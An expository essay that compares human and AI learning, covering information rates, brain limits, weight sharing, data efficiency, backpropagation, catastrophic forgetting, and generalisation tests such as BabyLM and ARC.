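In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people turn information into behaviour at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. They count only differences in behaviour that matter to the task. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

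The typist's fingers do not seem to cause the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorised an arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's other examples range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so nearly all of that information is lost before it can affect what a person does.

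Computers communicate much faster than people. The New York Times (2024) puts the download rate of a typical American home at 262 million bits a second, though that measures raw capacity rather than useful choices. We can apply the typist's measure, one bit per character, to a language model. Ishikawa cites a chip maker's own benchmark of more than 300 tokens a second, which at four characters per token is more than 1,200 bits a second in a single conversation.

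Several critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and are recorded ten times a second. But this treats every position as equally likely. Joints move smoothly and together, so each posture is largely predictable from the last. The company's figure is therefore too high, though Sauerbrei's point about unconscious processes still holds.

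The rate also may not be a fixed limit. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of people's movements from the corrections they made when something surprised them. The corrections contained more information when the task was harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated the capacity of the processes that select what reaches conscious thought at 3 to 4 bits a second. Ten bits a second is best read as a rough estimate for conscious, task-directed choice.

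*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why such a slow stream of choices can still produce rich behaviour. A cuber decides which face to turn, and practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details. Jiang adds that the measurements do not rule out a faster inner stream of plans that people never express. We also cannot infer from the rate how much thought goes into each choice. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces only about 5 bits in 600 seconds, even though her brain is active throughout.

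Zheng and Meister also use the rate to estimate how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, so the total is tiny compared with the capacity of the synapses. This estimate assumes that people take in very little information without noticing it. As evidence, they cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180. That adaptation amounts to log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. But learning to recognise faces or keep one's balance might require far more information than this, so the 4-gigabyte estimate is less certain than the rate of 10 bits a second.

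People can follow only one line of thought at a time, and this is the hardest part to explain. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause, since a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first nervous systems steered a body that could only be in one place at a time, and that human thought inherited their design. By contrast, an operator with enough chips can run 1,000 copies of a model at once.

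### What limits a biological brain?

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. In 2012, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or more than 500 for a human brain. An ape that lives on raw food can meet that need only by feeding for longer or having a smaller body. Signalling also takes a lot of energy. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, blowflies use about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, for each bit of visual information, which is at least 100,000 times the physical minimum.

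Larger brains also need longer wiring. Thicker fibres conduct faster, but doubling the speed of a fibre with an insulating sheath takes about four times the volume, because speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. Jiang describes a proposal that large brains compensate for the distance with a small number of thick, fast fibres, which could explain why brain rhythms have similar frequencies in small and large mammals. A nerve of fixed thickness can hold a few fast fibres or many slow ones that together carry more precise information. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* uses driving experiments to argue that a mixture of the two allows control to be both fast and accurate.

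Making neurons smaller saves space and shortens the wiring, and primates have done this better than rodents. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kg. But a neuron fires when channels in its membrane open, and they sometimes open at random. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin showed with simulations in 2005 that a single channel can set off a false spike in a fibre thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre. Zheng and Meister doubt that noise explains why we have so many neurons, because single neurons can be very precise. The two claims are compatible, since existing neurons may be precise because evolution has not made their fibres any thinner.

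A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but most of the brain's growth happens after birth. A newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argue that the energy a pregnant woman can supply, not the width of her pelvis, determines when a baby is born. Under either explanation, birth delays brain growth more than it limits adult brain size. Energy and wiring still matter after the skull has stopped growing.

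### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasts ordinary computing with what he calls mortal computation. An ordinary program is separate from the machine, so any suitable computer can run it. In mortal computation, what a system learns depends on the quirks of its particular hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. The brain works this way. A list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless to anyone else, because other people's neurons are connected differently.

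A neural network's weights are numbers in a file, so an operator can copy them exactly and run the copies on other computers. An operator can also save a model halfway through a task and resume it a year later, whereas a brain begins to suffer damage within minutes of losing oxygen. Researchers can change a single weight, observe the effect, and restore the earlier version if the change did harm. They often don't know which weights to change, but they can repeat the experiment on the same network as many times as they like.

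Copies of a network can also pool what they learn. Suppose three copies start with a certain weight at 0.50, and each trains on different examples. The first calculates that the weight should rise by 0.03, the second that it should fall by 0.01 and the third that it should rise by 0.04. The software applies the average change, a rise of 0.02, to every copy. Each copy now has a weight of 0.52, which reflects the examples that all three processed. Developers train large models this way across thousands of chips.

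People have to share knowledge through words and demonstrations, whereas digital models can share it by copying their weights. A model with 10¹² eight-bit weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits, which a link of 400 billion bits a second can transfer in 20 seconds. At 10 bits a second, the rate assumed here for a person, the transfer would take about 25,000 years. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, since a teacher does not transmit every synapse and a listener already knows a great deal. Hinton came to regard the ability to share weights as a major advantage of digital intelligence, and in 2023 he gave it as one reason for his growing worry that machines would surpass us.

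Simply averaging the weights of copies to combine what they have learned, however, works only while the copies remain nearly identical. If they train separately for long, the averaged weights may perform badly. Most released models have frozen weights, so what one copy works out in a conversation does not reach the others unless the developer collects it for later training. Identical copies also make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them is less useful for catching errors than asking a thousand people. Hinton also raises energy use, and suggests that mortal computation may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

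### How limits shape human intelligence

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that many features of human thought solve problems that arise from limited time, computation and communication. People live for only a few decades, so they have to learn from few examples, which requires a strong inductive bias to guide their guesses. Each person has only one brain, so people use shortcuts and break large problems into smaller ones. Because nobody can copy one brain's contents into another, people need language, teaching and culture to build on what others have learned.

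These limits connect Herrmann's theory with Cantlon and Piantadosi's. Skill at learning from others, which Herrmann emphasizes, is valuable because brains cannot share their contents directly. The larger capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasize relaxes the limit on computation without removing it. Griffiths concludes that a system without these limits need not think as we do. For example, a program that can play more games than a person could in many lifetimes has less need to learn quickly, and copies of a program that exchange weights do not have to explain anything to each other.

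Current AI systems still face some of the three limits, because users will wait only so long for an answer and computation costs money. These systems also learn from text written by people who had those limits, so they may pick up human habits of thought that they would not otherwise need. A language model's resemblance to a person is therefore weak evidence against Griffiths's argument.

Systems that learn without human examples are a better test. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It rediscovered many of the opening patterns that human experts use and later played some new ones more often. But it mastered the "ladder", a long chain of forced moves that people learn as beginners, only much later in its training. It had millions of games in which to learn the ladder, which a person can grasp by following one simple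 idea across the board.

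## Do humans learn more from less?

AlphaGo Zero's late discovery of the ladder fits a common claim about the ability to learn, that people need far less experience than machines to reach the same level of skill. Language is a good test of this claim because researchers can count the words a child hears and the words a model trains on.

### A hundred thousand times more words

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, used these figures to set the limits for a competition between small language models. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). If a word averages 1.3 tokens, as *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes, the ratio of the model's words to the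 child's is

(15 × 10¹² ÷ 1.3) ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 115,000

Other estimates change the ratio but leave it very large. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words by college age, which would lower the ratio to about 33,000. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which would raise the original ratio to nearly 280,000. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their totals.

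The ratio alone does not prove that people are better learners. Evolution may have given children some of what they would otherwise have to learn, children take in a great deal besides words, and a trained model can state far more facts than a child can.

### What evolution could have supplied

The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair has four possible values, or 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 775 megabytes. Even the lower estimate of the brain's synaptic memory, 59 terabytes, is about 76,000 times larger. Genes therefore cannot list the strength of every synapse the way a file lists the weights of a trained network, but they can specify how neurons connect and how synapses change with experience.

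At four characters per token, the child's 100 million words come to about 0.5 gigabytes of text, and Llama 3's training text comes to 60 terabytes. If we count the whole genome as extra reading, the child's total rises to 1.3 gigabytes, and Llama 3's is still about 46,000 times as large. Most of the genome also has nothing to do with language, and chimpanzees share nearly all of it. Listing the roughly 35 million single-letter differences between the two species would take only about 40 megabytes.

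But counting bits underestimates what evolution contributed, because a small inductive bias can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. To turn "the boy who has eaten can swim" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb, "can", to the front. A learner might instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence and say "has the boy who eaten can swim?" Most of the questions children hear fit both rules. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) describes neural networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, close to the lower estimate of what American children hear by age three. The networks tended to form questions based on word order, a kind of mistake children very rarely make. If a learner can already represent both rules, one bit is enough to specify which it tries first.

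Evolution needed an enormous number of lives to find such biases. If we count that search against people, we should also count decades of research into network design against language models. Chollet's measure includes neither, because it accounts for what a learner starts with but not for how much searching it took to find. Evolution therefore helps explain why people learn from so little, but it does not show that they need more data than they appear to.

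### Does a four-year-old have more data than a language model?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that children don't learn from less data at all. His calculation, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, starts from the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. He assumes that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

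He compares this with 10¹³ tokens of text at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which makes the child's total 58 times larger. In a later version, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

The arithmetic is correct, but 20 megabytes a second is probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 megabytes. At that rate, a four-year-old's two eyes would have sent the brain about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about the same as LeCun's later figure for text.

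Much of that information is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. If we count only the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister think affect behaviour, the child has used 72 megabytes. Text is repetitive too, but even at one bit per character, 10¹³ tokens contain about 5 × 10¹² bytes, or roughly 70,000 times as much as the child has used. So the child has either 58 times as much data as the model or a tiny fraction as much, depending on whether we count everything the child sees or only what affects behaviour.

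Blind children are better evidence than either total. LeCun says they get their data through touch (Brodsky, *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*). But touch carries much less information than sight, and blind children still become fluent speakers, although they often start talking later. So a huge quantity of visual data can't be what makes children efficient at learning language.

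Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience in *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024). An Australian child had worn a head camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, producing 61 hours of usable video, about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match video frames with transcripts of what people said at the time. The researchers then tested it on 22 words by having it pick the right picture out of four. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 67% for a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. With clean photographs of new objects, its accuracy fell to 35%.

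The study shows that a network without any built-in knowledge of language can learn some word meanings from a small sample of a child's experience. But the words were nearly all names of visible things, and people had already transcribed the speech. The network also couldn't choose what to look at. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes babies of about eight months who throw toys from their high chairs again and again to see whether they fall. He also says that networks learn much less easily from video than from text because they cannot predict every detail of the next frame. If he is right, giving today's networks as much video as a child sees would not make them learn as a child does.

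### More facts, or the same language?

A language model can answer questions about medieval tax law, enzyme names and thousands of minor footballers, so some of its extra training text must have covered things no child knows. We can roughly estimate how much it stores. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so it could store about 8 × 10¹¹ bits, or 0.07 bits for each word it trained on. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of English, most of it word meanings. Spread over 100 million words, that is 0.125 bits per word.

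By this measure, people and models learn similar amounts from each word. The comparison is very rough, since the model's figure is its capacity, which it may not fill, and the human figure leaves out everything people learn about the world from conversation. Still, it suggests that the ratio of 115,000 greatly exaggerates the difference in efficiency. A fairer test would train a model on only as many words as a child hears and examine it on what a child knows.

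In the BabyLM challenge, which Warstadt and colleagues began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In the first year, the winning models did better overall on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried giving the model simple material before harder material, but this rarely helped much.

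The 2025 contest also limited rereading. In its larger version, a model could read at most 1 billion words in total, including repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on BLiMP, some models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. None matched people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. One workshop paper found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. Adding pictures did not help much, since the only entry that used them scored below the organisers' own models.

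*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 contest. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in that track in early May was 80.75%. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time. To reach 80.5%, a conventional small model in *Reading Without a Reader* needed about 2,300 times as many words as the contest allows. For grammar, then, most of the gap between people and models disappears when engineers design a model to learn from little text. Wilcox (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the first contest, but adds that the models did not learn in ways plausible for a human mind.

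The gap is harder to close for learning from a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. Children learn new words quickly long before that age.

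In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Michael Frank measured how children's word learning speeds up, using parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ, assuming that the child hears words at a steady rate. If κ were 1, each word heard would count equally, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, odds of 1 in 1,000 at 12 months become about 1.55 to 1 at 24 months, so most children say the word by then.

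Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed close to 1. Part of the children's acceleration may come from better memory and faster processing as the brain matures, or from better control of the mouth, since parents reported what children said and not what they understood. Frank thinks children also use the language they already know to work out new words. A child who hears "the ibex is eating grass" can guess that an ibex is an animal. Large models can make the same guess, but only after training on far more text.

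### New letters and new games

In experiments on learning from very few examples, success depends heavily on what the learner already knows. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a neural network 8%, and a program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes 3.3%. The program had learned from 30 other alphabets how people usually draw strokes, so it could infer from a single example how someone had drawn the new character.

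By 2019, a neural network had cut the error rate to about 1.5%, using additional training data. Networks had closed the gap on the one task that most researchers had tried to improve, but Lake and his colleagues observed in a review that networks still could not do everything people do with a new character, such as drawing new versions of it, breaking it into strokes and inventing others in the same style.

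People also need less practice than computer programs to learn video games. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 926 hours of play, while the professional tester it was compared with had about two hours of practice. In a 2017 study by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, people playing unfamiliar games made progress in 15 minutes that took a similar program many hours. Reading the manual or briefly watching an expert helped them further.

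Tsividis and his colleagues later built a program that had built-in concepts of objects, goals and other agents, and used them to write a model of each game. In 2021 they reported that it learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people did. The same year, EfficientZero, a program without those built-in concepts, beat the human benchmark on a typical Atari game after two hours of play. It learned more from each frame by predicting what would happen next and using its predictions to plan. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, similarly tests current language models on unfamiliar puzzle games.

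People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked or behaved like anything familiar. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the most disguised version. Much of human efficiency in games therefore comes from prior knowledge, some inborn and some learned from years of climbing, falling and opening doors. A program that starts with random weights has to learn all of that from the game.

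### The energy it takes to learn

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy that people and machines use to learn. He counts the whole body, at 100 watts, because people use their bodies to gather information. Over 25 years that comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights. The brain alone would account for a fifth of this.

Larger models take far more energy to train. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of chip time to train the largest Llama 3 model. At the chips' maximum of 700 watts, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or as much energy as the bodies of nearly 1,000 people use in 25 years. This leaves out cooling and failed experiments. But a developer can copy a model once it is trained, whereas every person has to grow up separately. If a million people use the model, each user's share of the training energy is about 22 kilowatt-hours,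 which a human body uses in about nine days.

### How a network assigns blame

Nearly all large neural networks learn by backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The weight between the input and the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight between the hidden unit and the output is 3. For simplicity, each unit only multiplies the value it receives by the weight. The input is 2 and the correct output is 5.

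1. The program runs the network forwards. The hidden unit's value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3.
2. It compares the output with the correct answer. The output is 2 too low.
3. It works out the correction for the second weight by multiplying the error by the hidden unit's value: 2 × 1 = 2.
4. It passes the error back to the hidden unit. Any change in that unit has three times as much effect on the output, so its share of the error is 2 × 3 = 6.
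5. It works out the correction for the first weight by multiplying that share by the input: 6 × 2 = 12.
6. It moves each weight by a small fraction of its correction, here one hundredth. The weights become 0.62 and 3.02, and the output rises to about 3.74.

A network with a trillion weights learns in the same way, layer by layer from the output back to the input.

Brains probably do not do exactly this. In step 4, the program uses the second weight to send the error backwards, but a synapse passes its main signals in only one direction. A brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths, and nobody has found a mechanism for keeping the two sets matched. Experiments show that a synapse changes mainly in response to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to chemicals such as dopamine, which can signal that a reward was better than expected. However, Timothy Lillicrap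 and colleagues showed in 2016 that small networks can learn even if the error travels back through fixed random weights. So a brain could use something like backpropagation without matching every connection.

Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for signs of such a process in brain scans. To see where activity happens, they used fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs. To see when it happens, they used magnetic recordings of four people who saw 22,500. They ran photographs through eight vision networks and calculated the error signals that backpropagation would send to each layer. Then they tested whether a simple formula could predict brain activity from those signals.

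The networks' error signals could predict brain activity, especially in the higher visual areas and from half a second after the picture appeared. They also predicted some activity that the networks' ordinary forward signals did not. But if the brain used backpropagation, the match should have moved from the deeper layers to the earlier ones over time, and each layer's error signals should have matched the same part of the brain as its forward signals. Instead, the error signals from all layers matched best at the same moment, and early visual areas tended to match error signals from the deepest layers.

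Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and networks may represent images similarly but probably learn to do so differently. The result is evidence against the idea that the brain sends errors back in the same order as a network. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of error signal, because the errors came from the networks' training goals, which the brain may not share.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks human and AI learning could still be alike at a more general level. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that most successful AI learns gradually by comparing its guesses with a target, and that people may do so too, even if their brains do not use backpropagation. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that animals such as squirrels do not learn from labelled answers. Rothschild replies that the targets can come from the data itself. For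 example, a child who expects a sentence to end one way can compare that guess with the ending she hears.

Nobody has shown that children learn from less data because their brains use a different learning rule. In 2023 Hinton suggested that backpropagation might be better than the brain's method, because a large model stores far more general knowledge than any person does, with about a hundredth as many connections. But models are short of connections, while children are short of data. A child has at least a million synapses for every word she hears by age 13, whereas Llama 3 was trained on dozens of words for every weight. A method that stores a lot of knowledge in few connections may not be good at learning from few examples.

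### Learning new things without losing the old

People keep learning throughout their lives, but training a neural network on something new can abruptly erase what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They trained a network to add one to a number, and it lost nearly all of that ability as they trained it to add two.

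It happens because different tasks share weights. Suppose a network multiplies its first input by weight *a* and its second by weight *b*, then adds the results. For task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, so weights of 1 and 1 work. For task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. If the network now trains only on task B, *a* rises to 3 and *b* stays at 1, because an input of 0 gives it no correction. The answer to task A is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and the network would reach them if it trained on the two in turn.

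Neuroscientists call the underlying problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system that changes easily learns quickly but may overwrite old knowledge, while one that changes slowly keeps its knowledge but learns little from a single event. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain solves this with two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records individual events quickly. It then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes the new events with old ones.

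One illustration of the idea used a neural network that had been trained on facts about animals and then had to learn about penguins, which are birds but swim instead of flying. When it trained only on penguins, it became less accurate about other animals. When its training mixed penguins with the other animals, it learned more slowly but retained what it had learned before. The theory also explains why people with damage to the hippocampus often remember their childhood but cannot form new memories of events, and why rats' hippocampal cells repeat patterns from the day's exploration during sleep. Later experiments showed that the cortex can learn faster than the theory first implied if new information fits what an animal already knows.

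AI developers use replay too. DQN stored its recent play and trained on random samples of it. A language model's developers mix all their training text together, which prevents forgetting but makes adding knowledge later expensive, because training the finished model on only this week's news could damage what it learned before. Olin-Ammentorp points out that brains don't have separate phases for training and use, and can apply what they learn at once.

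Learning within a prompt partly makes up for this, because a model can use new information in its prompt right away, without the slow training that changes its weights. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models given such a book learn almost entirely from its example translations and little from its explanations of grammar.

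A prompt also holds little compared with a lifetime of experience. Several current models accept a million tokens, or about 770,000 words, which is as many as a child hears in six weeks to five months. Software can save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but a person who has learned to drive does not have to reread notes before every trip. Notes work better for facts than for skills that take a lot of practice.

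Recent work tries to add new knowledge to a model's weights without damaging what it already knows. When Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts by ordinary retraining, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. They then used a network with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots it used far more for the new facts than for other text. That model learned just as many new facts, but its score fell by only 11%. The method resembles the brain in one respect, because learning in the brain mainly changes the regions involved in an experience, as Olin-Ammentorp notes.

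Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study notes on passages and then retrain on those notes. It answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without rereading the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use learning within a prompt to train a model's weights. One copy of the model sees a worked example in its prompt and acts as the teacher, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the example. This is close to McClelland's account, with the prompt in place of the hippocampus. It caused less forgetting than ordinary training on the same examples. But researchers have tested these methods on short series of tasks or facts, whereas an adult has been adding to the same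 memory for decades. A machine would need to improve steadily over months of varied work before anyone could say that it learns continually in the same sense.

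## Do machines generalise and abstract as people do?

Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from the ones a system learned from. One way to generalise is abstraction, which means finding and using a rule or relation that holds across cases that look different. For example, a cook who notices that a little acid improves a soup, a stew and a salad can apply that rule to a dish she has never cooked. Most tests of abstraction measure the ability to learn, but only over a few examples or a few minutes of play.

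### Similar cases, new combinations and new rules

The easiest new cases closely resemble old ones, as when a network trained on photographs of cows has to label another photograph of a cow. A harder case combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. For example, a child who knows what "hop" and "backwards" mean can hop backwards the first time someone asks her to. In the hardest case, the learner has to work out a new rule, as when someone picks up a card game by watching others play.

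Neural networks have long done well on cases similar to their training examples, but sometimes for the wrong reason. Some networks that recognised cows in fields failed to recognise them on beaches, because grass had been a reliable clue in the training photographs. In a 2020 review, Robert Geirhos and colleagues called this shortcut learning. An ordinary test does not expose a shortcut if the test photographs show the same kinds of places as the training photographs.

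Neural networks used to have trouble combining familiar words in new ways. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were right more than 99% of the time on new commands chosen at random. But networks that had seen "jump" only on its own got nearly every combination such as "jump twice" wrong, even though they had seen other verbs with "twice".

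Five years later, Lake and Baroni built a network that passed this kind of test. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages, each of which it had to learn from a few examples. In one such language, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red ones, so "wif fep" had to mean three green ones. People answered about 81% of the questions as the grammar required, and the network did about as well. GPT-4 scored 58% at best. The network still failed on commands longer than any in its training, so it had learned to combine parts only in familiar ways.

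Current language models can follow requests that combine familiar parts in odd ways, such as a limerick about drainage law. But they have trained on trillions of words, so it is hard to tell whether a combination is new to them, and researchers who want to be sure have to invent the problems themselves.

### The altered alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem and compared its answers with those of university students. In one kind, the solver sees that "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and has to say what "i j k l" changes to, which is usually "i j k m". GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students on most of the problems but did worse on analogies between stories. Webb and his colleagues concluded that training on text had given GPT-3 a general ability to reason by analogy.

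Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on how often it had seen the ordinary alphabet, so they gave people and models the same kind of problem with the letters in a different order. If "e" and "m" change places, for example, the alphabet runs "a b c d m f" and, further on, "k l e n". If "a b c d" changes to "a b c m", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k e", because "e" now follows "l". People still did well, but GPT-3's and GPT-4's scores fell sharply. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) cite this and a similar study by Damian Hodel and Jevin West in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* as evidence that the models' success was fragile.

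Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered problems also tested keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to track the positions, it solved the problems about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, but some of the disputed problems required moving two letters along, which is harder. Lewis and Mitchell also found weaknesses that didn't involve alphabets. In number-grid puzzles, for instance, GPT models did worse when the missing number was not in the last position.

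The reply shows that poor bookkeeping caused at least part of the failure, but it does not explain the trouble with the grids of numbers. The dispute concerned only GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer.

### Working out a rule from a few grids

Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

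In one of the easier puzzles, every grid has three rows of three cells, and each row contains one grey cell. The first example is:

| Row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top | black, black, grey | green, green, green |
| Middle | black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Bottom | grey, black, black | red, red, red |

A grey cell on the left turns its row red, one in the middle turns it yellow and one on the right turns it green. In the second example, the grey cell is on the right in all three rows and the whole output is green, so it can't be that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. In the test grid, the grey cells are on the right, on the left and in the middle, so the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

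Other rules fit the same examples. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), for example, mentions a program that extends this puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, though a solver has little reason to think of it. A puzzle like this therefore tests both reasoning and whether the solver's inductive bias matches the puzzle writer's.

The winning program in the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Late that year, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76% or 88% on a different hidden set, depending on how much computation it used. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. In 2026 the foundation verified that Google's Gemini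 3.1 Pro scored 98%.

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. More than 400 people tried them, and the foundation kept only puzzles that some of them had solved. The average participant got about 60% right. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

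High scores on these two versions may owe a good deal to practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The hidden puzzles would then mostly be familiar to the model. The paper also cites a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning as evidence that it had seen a lot of ARC material. Models receive the grids as rows of digits, but Gemini wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, the usual ARC colours, without having been told this.

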